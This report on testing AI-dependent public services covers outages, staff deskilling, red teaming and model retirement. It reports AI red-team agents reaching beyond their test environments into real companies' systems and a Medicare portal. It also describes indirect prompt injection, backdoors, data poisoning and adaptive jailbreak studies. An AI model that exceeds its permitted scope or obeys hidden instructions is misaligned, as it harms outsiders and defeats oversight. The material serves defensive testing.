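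Some people said their money hadn't arrived. The department found no sign of a link to the attack and noted that a small number of payments go wrong anyway. If one payment in 10,000 normally fails, about 250 of 2.5 million daily payments will fail without any attack. An agency that knows its usual failure rate can tell whether an outage has raised it.

Staff regained access to at least some internal systems before the public could use the service again. Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people receive, came back online on 2 December, nearly six days after the shutdown, with a warning that access might be intermittent at first. New claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person, and the department gave no date for restoring its other services, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. Recovery is therefore worth testing in stages.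 A test should also include the surge that follows, when people who have delayed reporting a change all log in at once.

### How staff lose skill

Phones and paper are of little use if staff have forgotten how to do the job. The best-known evidence that using AI can erode skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot these growths. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

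The main comparison covered only examinations done without AI, 795 from about three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The size of the drop is uncertain given the number of patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI.

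The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because the two periods differed in other ways. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues attribute this mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which freed appointments for other patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or with less time. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

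Another figure in the study supports his caution. With the AI switched on, doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the 28.4 percent they found before it was introduced. A loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain that drop, because these doctors had the AI's help. The patients or the working conditions may also have changed, or the gap could be chance.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more:

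| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

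The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. An outage is more like the Polish case, since staff were using AI shortly before it and expect to use it again soon. The Polish study is therefore more relevant to outages, but it has the weaker design. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the effect is, and recommends measuring people's performance directly, both with and without AI.

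Finding growths on a screen is also a different skill from questioning a frightened caller, so a dispatch centre should do its own measurements. It should also try to find out whether staff have lost a skill or only a habit. A call-taker who has stopped asking about chest pain because the assistant usually does may need only a reminder, but one who no longer knows what the answers mean needs training.

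### Practising without the AI

In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They think staff can safely practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, provided the institution preserves the skills it will need if the tool is missing or wrong.

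The dispatch centre could start by having one call-taker at a time work without the assistant. That person handles 4.5 calls an hour instead of eight, so the centre's total capacity falls from 80 to 76.5, which it can absorb outside peak hours. To protect real callers, the assistant can keep running on a supervisor's screen, out of the call-taker's sight. The supervisor steps in if the assistant ranks a call as more urgent than the call-taker does. This also produces a record of every disagreement, so the centre can later check which ranking was right.

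One person's score can be a poor measure of skill. A call-taker who ranks one call in ten wrongly still has a 12 percent chance of a perfect score on 20 practice calls. The Polish researchers needed more than 1,400 examinations to detect a drop of six percentage points. The centre should therefore pool results from many people and months before it concludes that skill is declining, but it should correct any dangerous mistake immediately.

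How often people need to practise is also unclear. The centre could have half its staff practise every month and the other half every three months, then compare the groups after a year. People who joined after the centre began using the assistant may need full training first, because they have never done the job manually.

A full drill on the replica is also needed, because practice of this kind doesn't show what happens when everyone loses the assistant at once. The fault should occur during calls. If 60 calls arrive an hour and each lasts seven and a half minutes, seven or eight will usually be in progress when the assistant stops. If the address exists only in the assistant's transcript, the call-taker has to ask for it again, and a caller who has collapsed may no longer be able to answer.

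The drill should last at least four hours and include a change of shift. Observers can record how long it takes to answer the first call on paper, then count the calls handled and ranked correctly in each hour. If staff have only lost the habit of working without the AI system, they may do better in the second hour than in the first, though tiredness may worsen their results by the fourth. The planners should then redo the queue calculation, replacing the assumed 45 calls an hour with the rate staff sustain over the whole drill.

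Staff should also practise returning to the assistant. Someone first has to confirm that it works, for example by running a few test calls with known answers. After four hours at 45 calls an hour, the centre has 180 calls recorded on paper. Typing them in at two minutes each takes six hours of staff time, while 60 callers are waiting. The call-takers should clear the queue first, so the centre needs someone else to do the typing. Until that person finishes, the assistant will treat anyone who rings back about an earlier emergency as a new caller.

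## Testing against cyberattack

Planners can base most simulations of accidental faults on records of past ones. But an attacker chooses what to break and when, and tries something else if the first attempt fails, so a cyberattack test needs someone to search for weaknesses in the system being tested. Suppose the benefits office from the data corruption test adds an AI assistant. It reads the letters and payslips that claimants upload, summarises them for caseworkers, looks up records and can change the bank account that receives a benefit.

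### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on AI partly by the attacker's goal, such as stopping the service, making it give wrong answers or extracting private information (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). The table includes the main attacks from NIST's list and two kinds that an agency should add: false signals fed to sensors and break-ins to ordinary IT systems.

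| Attack | Example | What a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs | A claimant adjusts a form until the screening model pays at once | Whether staff notice a run of near-identical applications |
| Hidden instructions | An uploaded letter contains text meant for the assistant | Whether the assistant obeys, and whether it can act without approval |
| Poisoned data | Someone slips false cases into the records a model learns from | Whether the office can trace who added each record |
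| Deceived sensors | Someone tampers with a river gauge or disguises an object from a camera | Whether a second source contradicts the first |
| Overload | Requests that need unusually heavy computation slow the system for everyone | Whether the office can limit one user's requests |
| Compromised provider | An altered model arrives as a routine update | Whether staff run known cases before the update goes live |
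| Compromised ordinary IT | An intruder logs in with a caseworker's password | How soon anyone notices |

Hiding instructions in outside material, which researchers call *indirect prompt injection*, works because an AI agent usually receives that material and its developer's instructions as one combined input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares this to an old computer security problem in which a system fails to separate trusted commands from untrusted data.

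Poisoning is harder to test. Its most troublesome form is the *backdoor*, which leaves the model behaving normally until it encounters a trigger that the attacker planted in the training data. The National Academies committee concluded that nobody can test every possible trigger. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing a thousand a second would take about 32 years. The committee suggests making the model fail on purpose, as if someone had set off a backdoor, and checking whether the monitoring software detects the failure. This works for attacks that lower overall performance. A backdoor that approves one person's claim wouldn't noticeably change any total, so the office also has to restrict and record access to the training data.

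An attacker may be able to deceive sensors without touching a computer. The committee lists camouflage and concealment among the physical methods, and mentions an experiment in which a model mistook an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. The county flood office can reuse its sensor tests, but it should choose the faults as an attacker would. Comparing neighbouring gauges usually reveals one that is drifting, but an attacker could avoid detection by making two neighbours wrong by the same amount during the worst flood of the year.

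Vassilev and colleagues' list excludes attacks on the computers and networks beneath an AI system, which they leave to ordinary cybersecurity classifications. An agency that tested only the attacks on their list could therefore miss the most likely route of attack, since the National Academies committee found that conventional threats often outweigh the new ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is helping to investigate the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the agency said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at low cost. Such weaknesses are common. In July, Singapore's auditor found that four servers supporting an investment system at the state fund GIC had missed deadlines for security updates, according to Khaleej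 Times' *Governments warned* (2026). A missed update on the server that stores the assistant's documents could matter more than malicious text in a letter.

### A threat-led test in Europe

A *threat-led* test imitates the attackers most likely to target an organisation and follows their attack through its staff, procedures and technology. The European Central Bank (ECB) first published a method for such tests, Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER), in May 2018, according to its *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). The guide applies the method to large banks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the full method, which organisations outside finance may also use.

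Only a small group inside the organisation, the control team, knows about the test. The staff who defend its systems don't, because the test is meant to measure whether they would detect a real attack. In other exercises, staff at least know that a test is coming.

An outside company first gathers the intelligence a real attacker would want. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that resemble the organisation's own, and useful details employees have posted on social media. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack and proposes scenarios based on real cases. The control team selects at least three, which together must threaten the availability of the service, the accuracy of its data and the confidentiality of its information. For the benefits office, these might be an attack that locks the claims system, one that redirects payments and one that steals medical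 letters. One scenario may use methods nobody has seen yet.

The red team then spends at least 12 weeks attacking the live systems, trying to reach agreed targets called *flags*. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a *leg-up*, such as a login, and record that it did so. The control team can't hand over the flag or switch off a defence. Leg-ups help make up for the advantages of real attackers, who may have months to prepare and can break laws that the red team has to obey. Without leg-ups, an organisation with one good outer defence would learn nothing about what lies behind it.

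Afterwards, the red team and the defenders each write a report and go through the attack together. The organisation draws up a repair plan, and a test manager from the authority signs a statement that the test followed the rules. The statement doesn't certify that the organisation is secure, and the ECB doesn't give a pass or fail.

A repair plan is useful only if someone can check it. The benefits office could promise, for example, that from 1 March a caseworker will phone the claimant before any change of bank account, and that the red team will repeat the attack two weeks later. A promise to "improve the security of payments" would be hard to check. The deadlines may have to be short. According to Khaleej Times, from January 2027 Anthropic will by default wait 30 days, down from 90, before disclosing serious flaws it has reported to software makers.

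The ECB acknowledges that testing live systems can crash them or destroy data. It is less cautious than Britain's PRA, which says a live test should pose no material risk of disruption, and relies on safeguards instead. The organisation checks its backups before the test and reassesses the risks as the test goes on. Contracts forbid acts such as bribing or threatening employees, destroying equipment without permission and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. The control team includes people at the top of the incident-reporting chain, so that they can stop a worried defender's report from reaching the police. The team can also halt the test at any time.

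Preparation alone can take up to six months, and the ECB considers one test every three years normal. A county benefits office probably couldn't afford to test even that often, but it could use the same method for a smaller yearly exercise with one scenario, one flag and a red team from a neighbouring agency.

### What changes when the target is an AI system

In the intelligence phase, the red team also needs to learn which model the assistant runs on, which documents it reads and what it can do without a person's approval. The provider has to agree to the test, since an attack on the benefits office's assistant sends requests to the provider's computers. When a TIBER-EU test covers several organisations, including a technology supplier, at least one scenario has to involve the supplier's systems. An agency should ask for a similar requirement in its contract with the provider.

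Repeating an attack matters more with AI than with most ordinary software, because the same input can produce different outputs. CAISI tried five harmful tasks on an AI agent, such as running a malicious program and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average on a single attempt, and 80 percent after 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, practically all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the average must combine attacks that work easily with others that hardly ever work. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the rarer successes may do the most harm.

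A successful attack may also leave the caseworker with a summary that looks normal. The red team should therefore check the payment records for evidence of the attack, and the office should measure how long staff take to notice a changed account. To protect real claimants, the red team can hide its instructions in letters from the invented claimants already used as known cases, with payments to them blocked.

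Testers should not poison a live system's training data, because the false records may remain after the test and affect every later version of the model. A replica is safer, as long as nobody uses its data for real training.

A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods have no mathematical proof of security, and that many defences have been adopted simply because they seem to work. The repair plan should therefore limit what the assistant can do if an attack succeeds. NIST's request for advice on securing agents, in the Federal Register (2026), mentions *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access it needs. If the benefits assistant can suggest a new bank account but not enter one, a hidden instruction can still mislead a caseworker but can't redirect the money by itself.

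### Why a list of attacks goes out of date

Rerunning the same list of attacks each year isn't enough, as CAISI's first experiment, published in January 2025, shows. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then among the best at resisting hidden instructions. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from researchers at ETH Zurich, where it carried out ordinary tasks and came across data containing an attack.

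The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office. They tested the attacks on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack couldn't succeed merely because it fitted the examples. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulations of banking, travel and a messaging service, although the red-teamers hadn't designed them for those settings.

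An agency that ran only the old list would have concluded that the model resisted almost nine in ten attacks. The list had become easy partly because the upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did.

Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make defences, as well as models, look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Some protect against hidden instructions, and others against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get round a model's own rules. The researchers used *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly tries an input, observes how the system responds, and revises the input. Software carried out most of the attacks, and more than 500 people also took part through a competition. Attack success rates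 exceeded 90 percent for most of the defences.

One defence, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96 percent of the adaptive ones. Another, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, let through 76 percent of attacks from software that had no information about how the defence worked, and 95 percent when the attacker had that information. Keeping a defence secret therefore helped only a little, so an agency loses little realism by describing its defences to the red team.

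These rates don't predict what would happen to a benefits office, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. When they tested filters, they also showed the attacker the filter's confidence score, which a claimant wouldn't normally see. They also think filters are worth having against careless attackers. But their results show that a near-zero score on a fixed list is very weak evidence of how a system would withstand a determined attacker.

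Later tests found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports one of them.

In *AutoDojo* (2026), the highest attack success rate on one small model, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on one model, let through 28 percent of attacks in the study's low-budget adaptive test, compared with 71 percent in a higher-budget test by Nasr and colleagues. The set-ups differed, so the gap may not come from the attacker's budget alone.

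*AutoDojo* also found that several defences protected against attacks, especially those that restrict the system around the model, which is another argument for least privilege. Attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague. "Deal with this letter" may therefore be a riskier instruction than "list the dates and amounts in this letter", and the office can test both.

### Competitions and swarms

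People are a good source of new attacks. On a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the human participants together beat the defences every time, while automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in the final reply to the user.

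Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. Even the lowest rate could matter to a busy office. If 100 of its 10,000 monthly claims contained attacks of this quality, and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success that month would be 39 percent. The real risk should be lower, because the participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not a measure of how often they happen.

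An agency with a small budget can borrow attacks from such competitions, but it should choose them carefully. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Testing a strong model only with attacks that beat weak ones could therefore make it look safer than it is. The organisers have also kept renewing the competition, which ran in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

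By the autumn of 2026, fewer than 1 percent of attacks carried over from the competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that searched for attacks in parallel, shared notes and studied one another's best attempts. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the agents tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs during a conversation about tutoring.

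The strongest attackers successfully attacked even the most robust models, and every model was significantly less resistant when the researchers used more capable attackers. The same model could therefore look fairly safe or quite vulnerable depending on the attacker, so an agency's report should always state which AI model the attackers used, if any, and how many attempts they made.

Most of the unwanted actions were harmless, and a model might refuse a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the Gemini models' usual protections. Both choices make the test a good guide to whether a model can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, but a poor guide to how often a finished service would cause harm. Several models that anyone can download and run, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, resisted the attacks poorly despite high scores on tests of general ability. An agency that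 runs such a model on its own computers for privacy should test for this weakness before connecting the model to any tools.

The old list of attacks is still worth keeping. If an attack that failed last year succeeds after an update, the update has probably broken something, and checking for this takes little effort. But the agency also needs to search afresh for weaknesses each year and after any change to the model.

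### Tests that reach outsiders

A strong AI attacker can also escape from the test and reach outside systems, including those of public services. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had entered real companies' systems. An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Newer models may behave better and still be unsafe to run unsupervised. Anthropic's Siren study of November 2026 put agents in deliberately weakened environments. According to a consultant quoted by Khaleej Times, recent models still reached outside their boundaries but made much less improper use of what they found than older ones did. An agency that uses AI agents as its red team should assume they will at some point try to get outside the test environment.

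The first safeguard is to isolate the replica from the internet, except for a single connection to the model's provider if the model runs elsewhere. Imitations can stand in for outside services such as the bank or the tax office. The replica must not contain working passwords, because they may open the real system. Before the agents start, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the replica and confirm that the attempt fails.

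The agency also needs a written scope that lists the systems, accounts and methods the red team may use, the test dates, and who gave permission. Human testers understand an instruction such as "do not contact the tax office" and can lose a contract for ignoring it. An AI agent may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task, so the agency has to enforce the same limits with network controls.

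Monitoring shows whether those limits hold. The agency should record the agents' actions on a separate machine that the agents can't alter. It should also set an alarm for any attempt, even a failed one, to reach something outside the scope, since a later attempt may succeed.

The stop procedure has to be fast. If 20 agents each act once every five seconds, and the person on watch needs ten minutes to find a manager, the agents will take another 2,400 actions in that time. The person on watch therefore needs the authority to stop the test. Stopping should mean cutting the connection and cancelling the agents' passwords, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction to stop. Staff then preserve the records, warn any outsiders the agents reached, and help to remove whatever the agents left behind.

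An agency should also practise responding when another organisation's test reaches its systems. For example, a company might phone to say that its test agent logged in to the benefits portal last night. Staff need to know whom to pass the call to, how to confirm that it is genuine, and how to find out which claimants' records the agent opened.

### The American tabletop exercises

Discussing such incidents carries almost none of these risks. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour tabletop exercise on an attack against an AI system. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments, brought together more than 50 specialists to work out how they would share information and coordinate a response. A second exercise followed in September, and CISA used both to prepare a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, published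 in January 2025.

The subject suited a discussion because a provider may be the first to notice an altered model, while only the agencies that use it can tell which decisions it affected, so each needs to know what to ask the other. But because nobody attacked a working system, the exercises couldn't show how long a real attack would have gone unnoticed or whether the records needed to trace it existed. The participants were specialists, so the exercises also couldn't show how a county office with two people on duty at night would cope.

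A benefits office could combine the two approaches. One afternoon, the facilitator announces that the provider has phoned to say that someone may have tampered with an update nine days ago. Staff decide who switches the assistant off, what to tell claimants and which questions to ask the provider. The next morning, they use the replica to try to list every decision the assistant influenced in those nine days, while an observer times them.

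## What a passed test proves, and for how long

An agency can repeat a test on a replica hundreds of times overnight, but a full exercise with staff takes weeks or months to plan, so only replica tests can show that a failure is rare. Full exercises are better at finding problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a locked cupboard. Evidence from both kinds of test weakens as the service changes.

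### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the dispatch centre wants to know how its AI assistant copes when part of a caller's speech drops out. It plays urgent calls with gaps in the sound to the replica and counts a failure whenever the assistant ranks a call too low. The reasoning is the same as for the benefits office's known cases. If the assistant fails on a share p of such calls, n independent calls all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the centre needs enough calls to bring that down to 5 percent:

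n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 percent, the calculation gives 298.07 calls, which Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* rounds up to 299. After 299 calls without a failure, the centre can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent or higher would produce such a run at most one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
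|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last figure is also a worked example in the manual for reliability, an engineering software package. For 30 runs or more, dividing three by the number of clean runs gives almost the same limit.

MD+DI, a magazine for makers of medical devices, warns that people tend to overlook how high the true failure rate could still be after a test with no failures. At 60 calls an hour, a rate just under 1 percent could mean one wrong ranking about every hour and forty minutes if all the calls had gaps like these.

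If one of the 299 calls goes wrong, the centre can't exclude it and continue. A test that allowed for one failure from the start would need 473 calls to support the same claim. If engineers repair the fault, they have changed the system, so the count starts again from zero.

The formula also requires independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. Playing the same recording 299 times to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one test. Repetition is more useful with a language model, whose answers can vary, but it still provides no evidence about how the model handles other calls.

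Runs can also be related in less obvious ways. The county flood office has recordings of 20 floods, and freezing a gauge at 15 different moments in each gives it 300 runs. If the runs were independent, 300 clean ones would rule out failure rates above 1 percent. But the result may depend almost entirely on the flood, because the model works in slow floods and fails in sudden ones. The office would then have only 20 independent results, which, if all clean, rule out only failure rates above 14 percent. It would learn more from new floods than from freezing the gauge at more moments in the same ones.

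The rate also applies only to the mix of cases in the test, so a test with 299 clean letters gives very little evidence of how the assistant would handle a letter written to fool it.

### What a yearly exercise can show

At one full exercise a year, 299 clean results would take 299 years. After five clean exercises, the centre can rule out only failure rates above 45 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The true rate may well be much lower, but the exercises alone can't show it. Even the 45 percent figure holds only if the failure rate stayed the same for five years, and by then the centre has probably replaced the model and some of the staff.

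Besides a pass or a fail, an exercise uncovers specific problems, which helps justify the months of planning. Many of these problems are present every time. If the night shift can't get at the paper triage cards, the first exercise at night will reveal it, and nobody needs statistics to act on it. Exercises are less good at catching occasional problems. A problem that disrupts one in five exercises on average, such as a supervisor who is sometimes out of reach, has a 33 percent chance of staying hidden through five yearly exercises.

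An exercise produces measurements as well as a pass or fail result, and the centre should keep both. A four-hour drill at 45 calls an hour gives 180 handling times and shows how the pace changes as people tire, although the calls aren't independent, since the same shift handled them all on the same day. If the longest wait was two minutes last year and is four minutes and fifty seconds this year, the centre has met its five-minute tolerance both times, but it will probably fail next year unless something improves.

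Repeating one scenario every year makes results easier to compare, but it also lets staff learn the scenario, so a faster response may only show that they remember last year's test. To reduce this effect, the centre can keep the fault the same and change the hour, the shift and the first symptom.

### How a result ages

A test result applies only to the version of the service that the agency tested. A new model changes the service, and so does a rewritten set of instructions for the assistant, a new source of address records, or an update to the phone software. The agency needs to list in writing beforehand which changes it counts as material, because someone can always argue afterwards that a change was minor.

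Suppose material changes arrive at random, r of them a year on average, and the agency tests every T years. The chance that nothing has changed by a time t after the test is e^(−rt). The average of this chance over the whole interval is (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT), which is the share of time the service can be expected to run on the version the agency tested. The expected share of time on an untested version is the remainder:

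U = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Material changes a year | Yearly tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 75% | 37% | 15% |
| 12 | 92% | 68% | 37% |

With four changes a year, a service that passes its yearly test spends three-quarters of its time on a version that nobody has tested in full. Most changes probably leave most of the service working as before, and many make it better, but the agency can't cite last year's pass as evidence of that.

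The timing of changes is not entirely random, so an agency can schedule its tests to follow them. If a supplier updates its software on the first day of every quarter, an agency that tests the day after each update runs a tested version nearly all the time, while one that tests the day before each update almost never does.

A test result can go out of date even if the software stays the same, because staff who practised manual triage in January may have forgotten part of it by November.

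### How much notice providers give

The change an agency controls least is the retirement of the AI model its service runs on. OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) (*Model lifecycle*) all publish minimum notice periods. Microsoft's apply to Azure Government, its cloud service for US public bodies. AWS's apply to models launched since 7 September 2026 on Bedrock, its service offering models from several companies.

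| Service | Minimum notice | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | Requests fail |
| OpenAI, specialised versions | 3 months | Requests fail |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes only about 2 weeks | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Azure Government | 60 days, with a further warning at 30 | Some customers move to a new model automatically |
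| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail |

These notice periods can shrink. OpenAI makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns. On 14 October 2026, it also gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. A user of OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that this came "without required notice". In an earlier version of *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice. Every retirement date Anthropic has set since December 2025 fell 60 to 62 days after the notice.

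Different companies can also retire the same model on different dates. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Anthropic models they offer, so an agency has to follow the notices of the company it buys from. Staff who use a chatbot through its website may get even less warning. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, but would keep them available to software developers for the time being.

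An agency may be able to use only a little of the notice period before a model is retired. In Azure Government, a model normally retires 18 months after its launch in Microsoft's commercial cloud. Its replacement appears in the commercial cloud about 90 days before the retirement date, but in the government cloud only about 30 days before. An agency that is not allowed to send real records to the commercial cloud could start testing there with invented cases. It would then have about a month to test the replacement in the government cloud, fix any failures and test again.

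For standard deployments, Microsoft then switches the agency to the new model automatically if a suitable one is available. The service keeps running but may start to give different answers, which can start a silent failure if nobody has read the notices. Customers with reserved capacity must switch models themselves, or every request fails. The notices go to the subscription owner, who may work in IT and never have met the people who answer the phones. An agency can test this by asking how long last year's notice took to reach the service's manager.

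The provider's terms also affect backup models. Once a Bedrock model has a retirement date, a customer who doesn't use it for 15 days may lose access. An agency that uses its backup model only during exercises could find it unavailable when it is needed, so it should send the model a few requests every week.

Testing tools can also be withdrawn. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its model evaluation service on 30 November. An agency should keep its test cases and results in its own files, because it can't compare this year's model with last year's if the old scores were lost with the supplier's tool.

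Retirements probably force about one change a year per model, or slightly fewer, rather than four. Anthropic says it has deprecated most models around a year after release, and the older Bedrock policy, in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, keeps a model available for at least 12 months. At that rate, a service tested yearly still runs an untested version about a third of the time, before counting the agency's own changes.

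An agency also has to decide what to do if the replacement fails the test, because the old model will be retired anyway. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running, and AWS mentions private arrangements between customers and providers. Otherwise the agency needs a different model that has already passed, or enough trained staff to work by hand until one does. It won't have time to arrange either if it starts testing a week before the retirement date.

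### Intervals in existing law

Laws on testing in other fields mostly set fixed intervals. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms' computer systems. Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation* and *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduce its main testing duties, and *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, also from Advisera, has a related rule for certain small firms. American grid operators follow standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). MRO, a regional body that enforces them, lists the testing intervals for recovery plans, and an older filing on OMB.report gives the testing interval for restoring power after a blackout.

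| Who | What they test | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms, except the very smallest | All systems behind critical or important functions | Every year |
| EU financial firms that the authorities select | Live systems, with a threat-led test | Every 3 years, unless the authority changes it |
| Small EU firms under simplified rules | Backup and restoration | Every year, or upon every major change to the continuity plan |
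| US grid operators | Plans for recovering computer systems (standard CIP-009-6) | Every 15 months |
| US grid operators | Plans for restoring power (older filing) | Every 5 years |

The intervals are less comparable than they look, because the laws accept very different things as a test. A grid operator can meet the 15-month rule with a tabletop exercise, or by recovering from a real incident. A real recovery is better evidence than a discussion, but it covers only the fault that happened to occur. The five-year rule accepts simulations and the analysis of real events as well as tests. A bank's yearly duty may involve anything from a scan for known weaknesses to a full scenario. An agency that copies "yearly" from one of these laws has therefore decided very little until it also says what staff must do. (NERC has also written a later version of the recovery standard, NERC's *CIP-009-7*,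 so grid operators have to check which one applies to them.)

DORA does not set a fixed interval for every test. The official text on EUR-Lex requires firms to test their backup and restoration procedures "periodically". Senior technology staff must, however, report to the firm's management at least once a year on what they have learned from tests and real incidents.

None of these intervals was designed for a service whose model may change several times a year. If a public agency made four material changes a year and ran threat-led tests every three years, its service would spend 92 percent of the time on a version that no such test had covered. FMA's *Digital operational resilience testing*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, calls such tests very resource-intensive, so a less demanding check has to cover the versions released between them.

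### Yearly, triggered or continuous

The argument for a fixed yearly test is mainly about people and institutions. The test happens whether or not anyone notices a change or admits that it matters. It also catches the effects of gradual changes that would never prompt a test individually, such as 11 updates that were each too minor to test, or staff turnover that leaves a team in which half the people have never worked without the software. A yearly test fits annual budgets and rosters, and inspectors can easily check whether it took place. The weakness is that it usually happens at the wrong time. An agency that tests in March and gets a new model in April will wait 11 months to find out how that model performs in a storm.

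A test triggered by change comes when the risk does. Suppose the agency tests each new version two weeks after it arrives. The service is then on an untested version only if something changed in the past two weeks. With r changes a year and a delay of d years, the share of time is:

1 − e^(−rd)

For four changes a year, this is 14 percent, almost the same as with monthly tests, but it takes an average of four tests a year instead of 12. The agency can do better still with changes it controls by testing before the new version goes live. Springlex (2022) reproduces a rule of this kind from DORA. It requires central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to look for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any software that supports a critical function.

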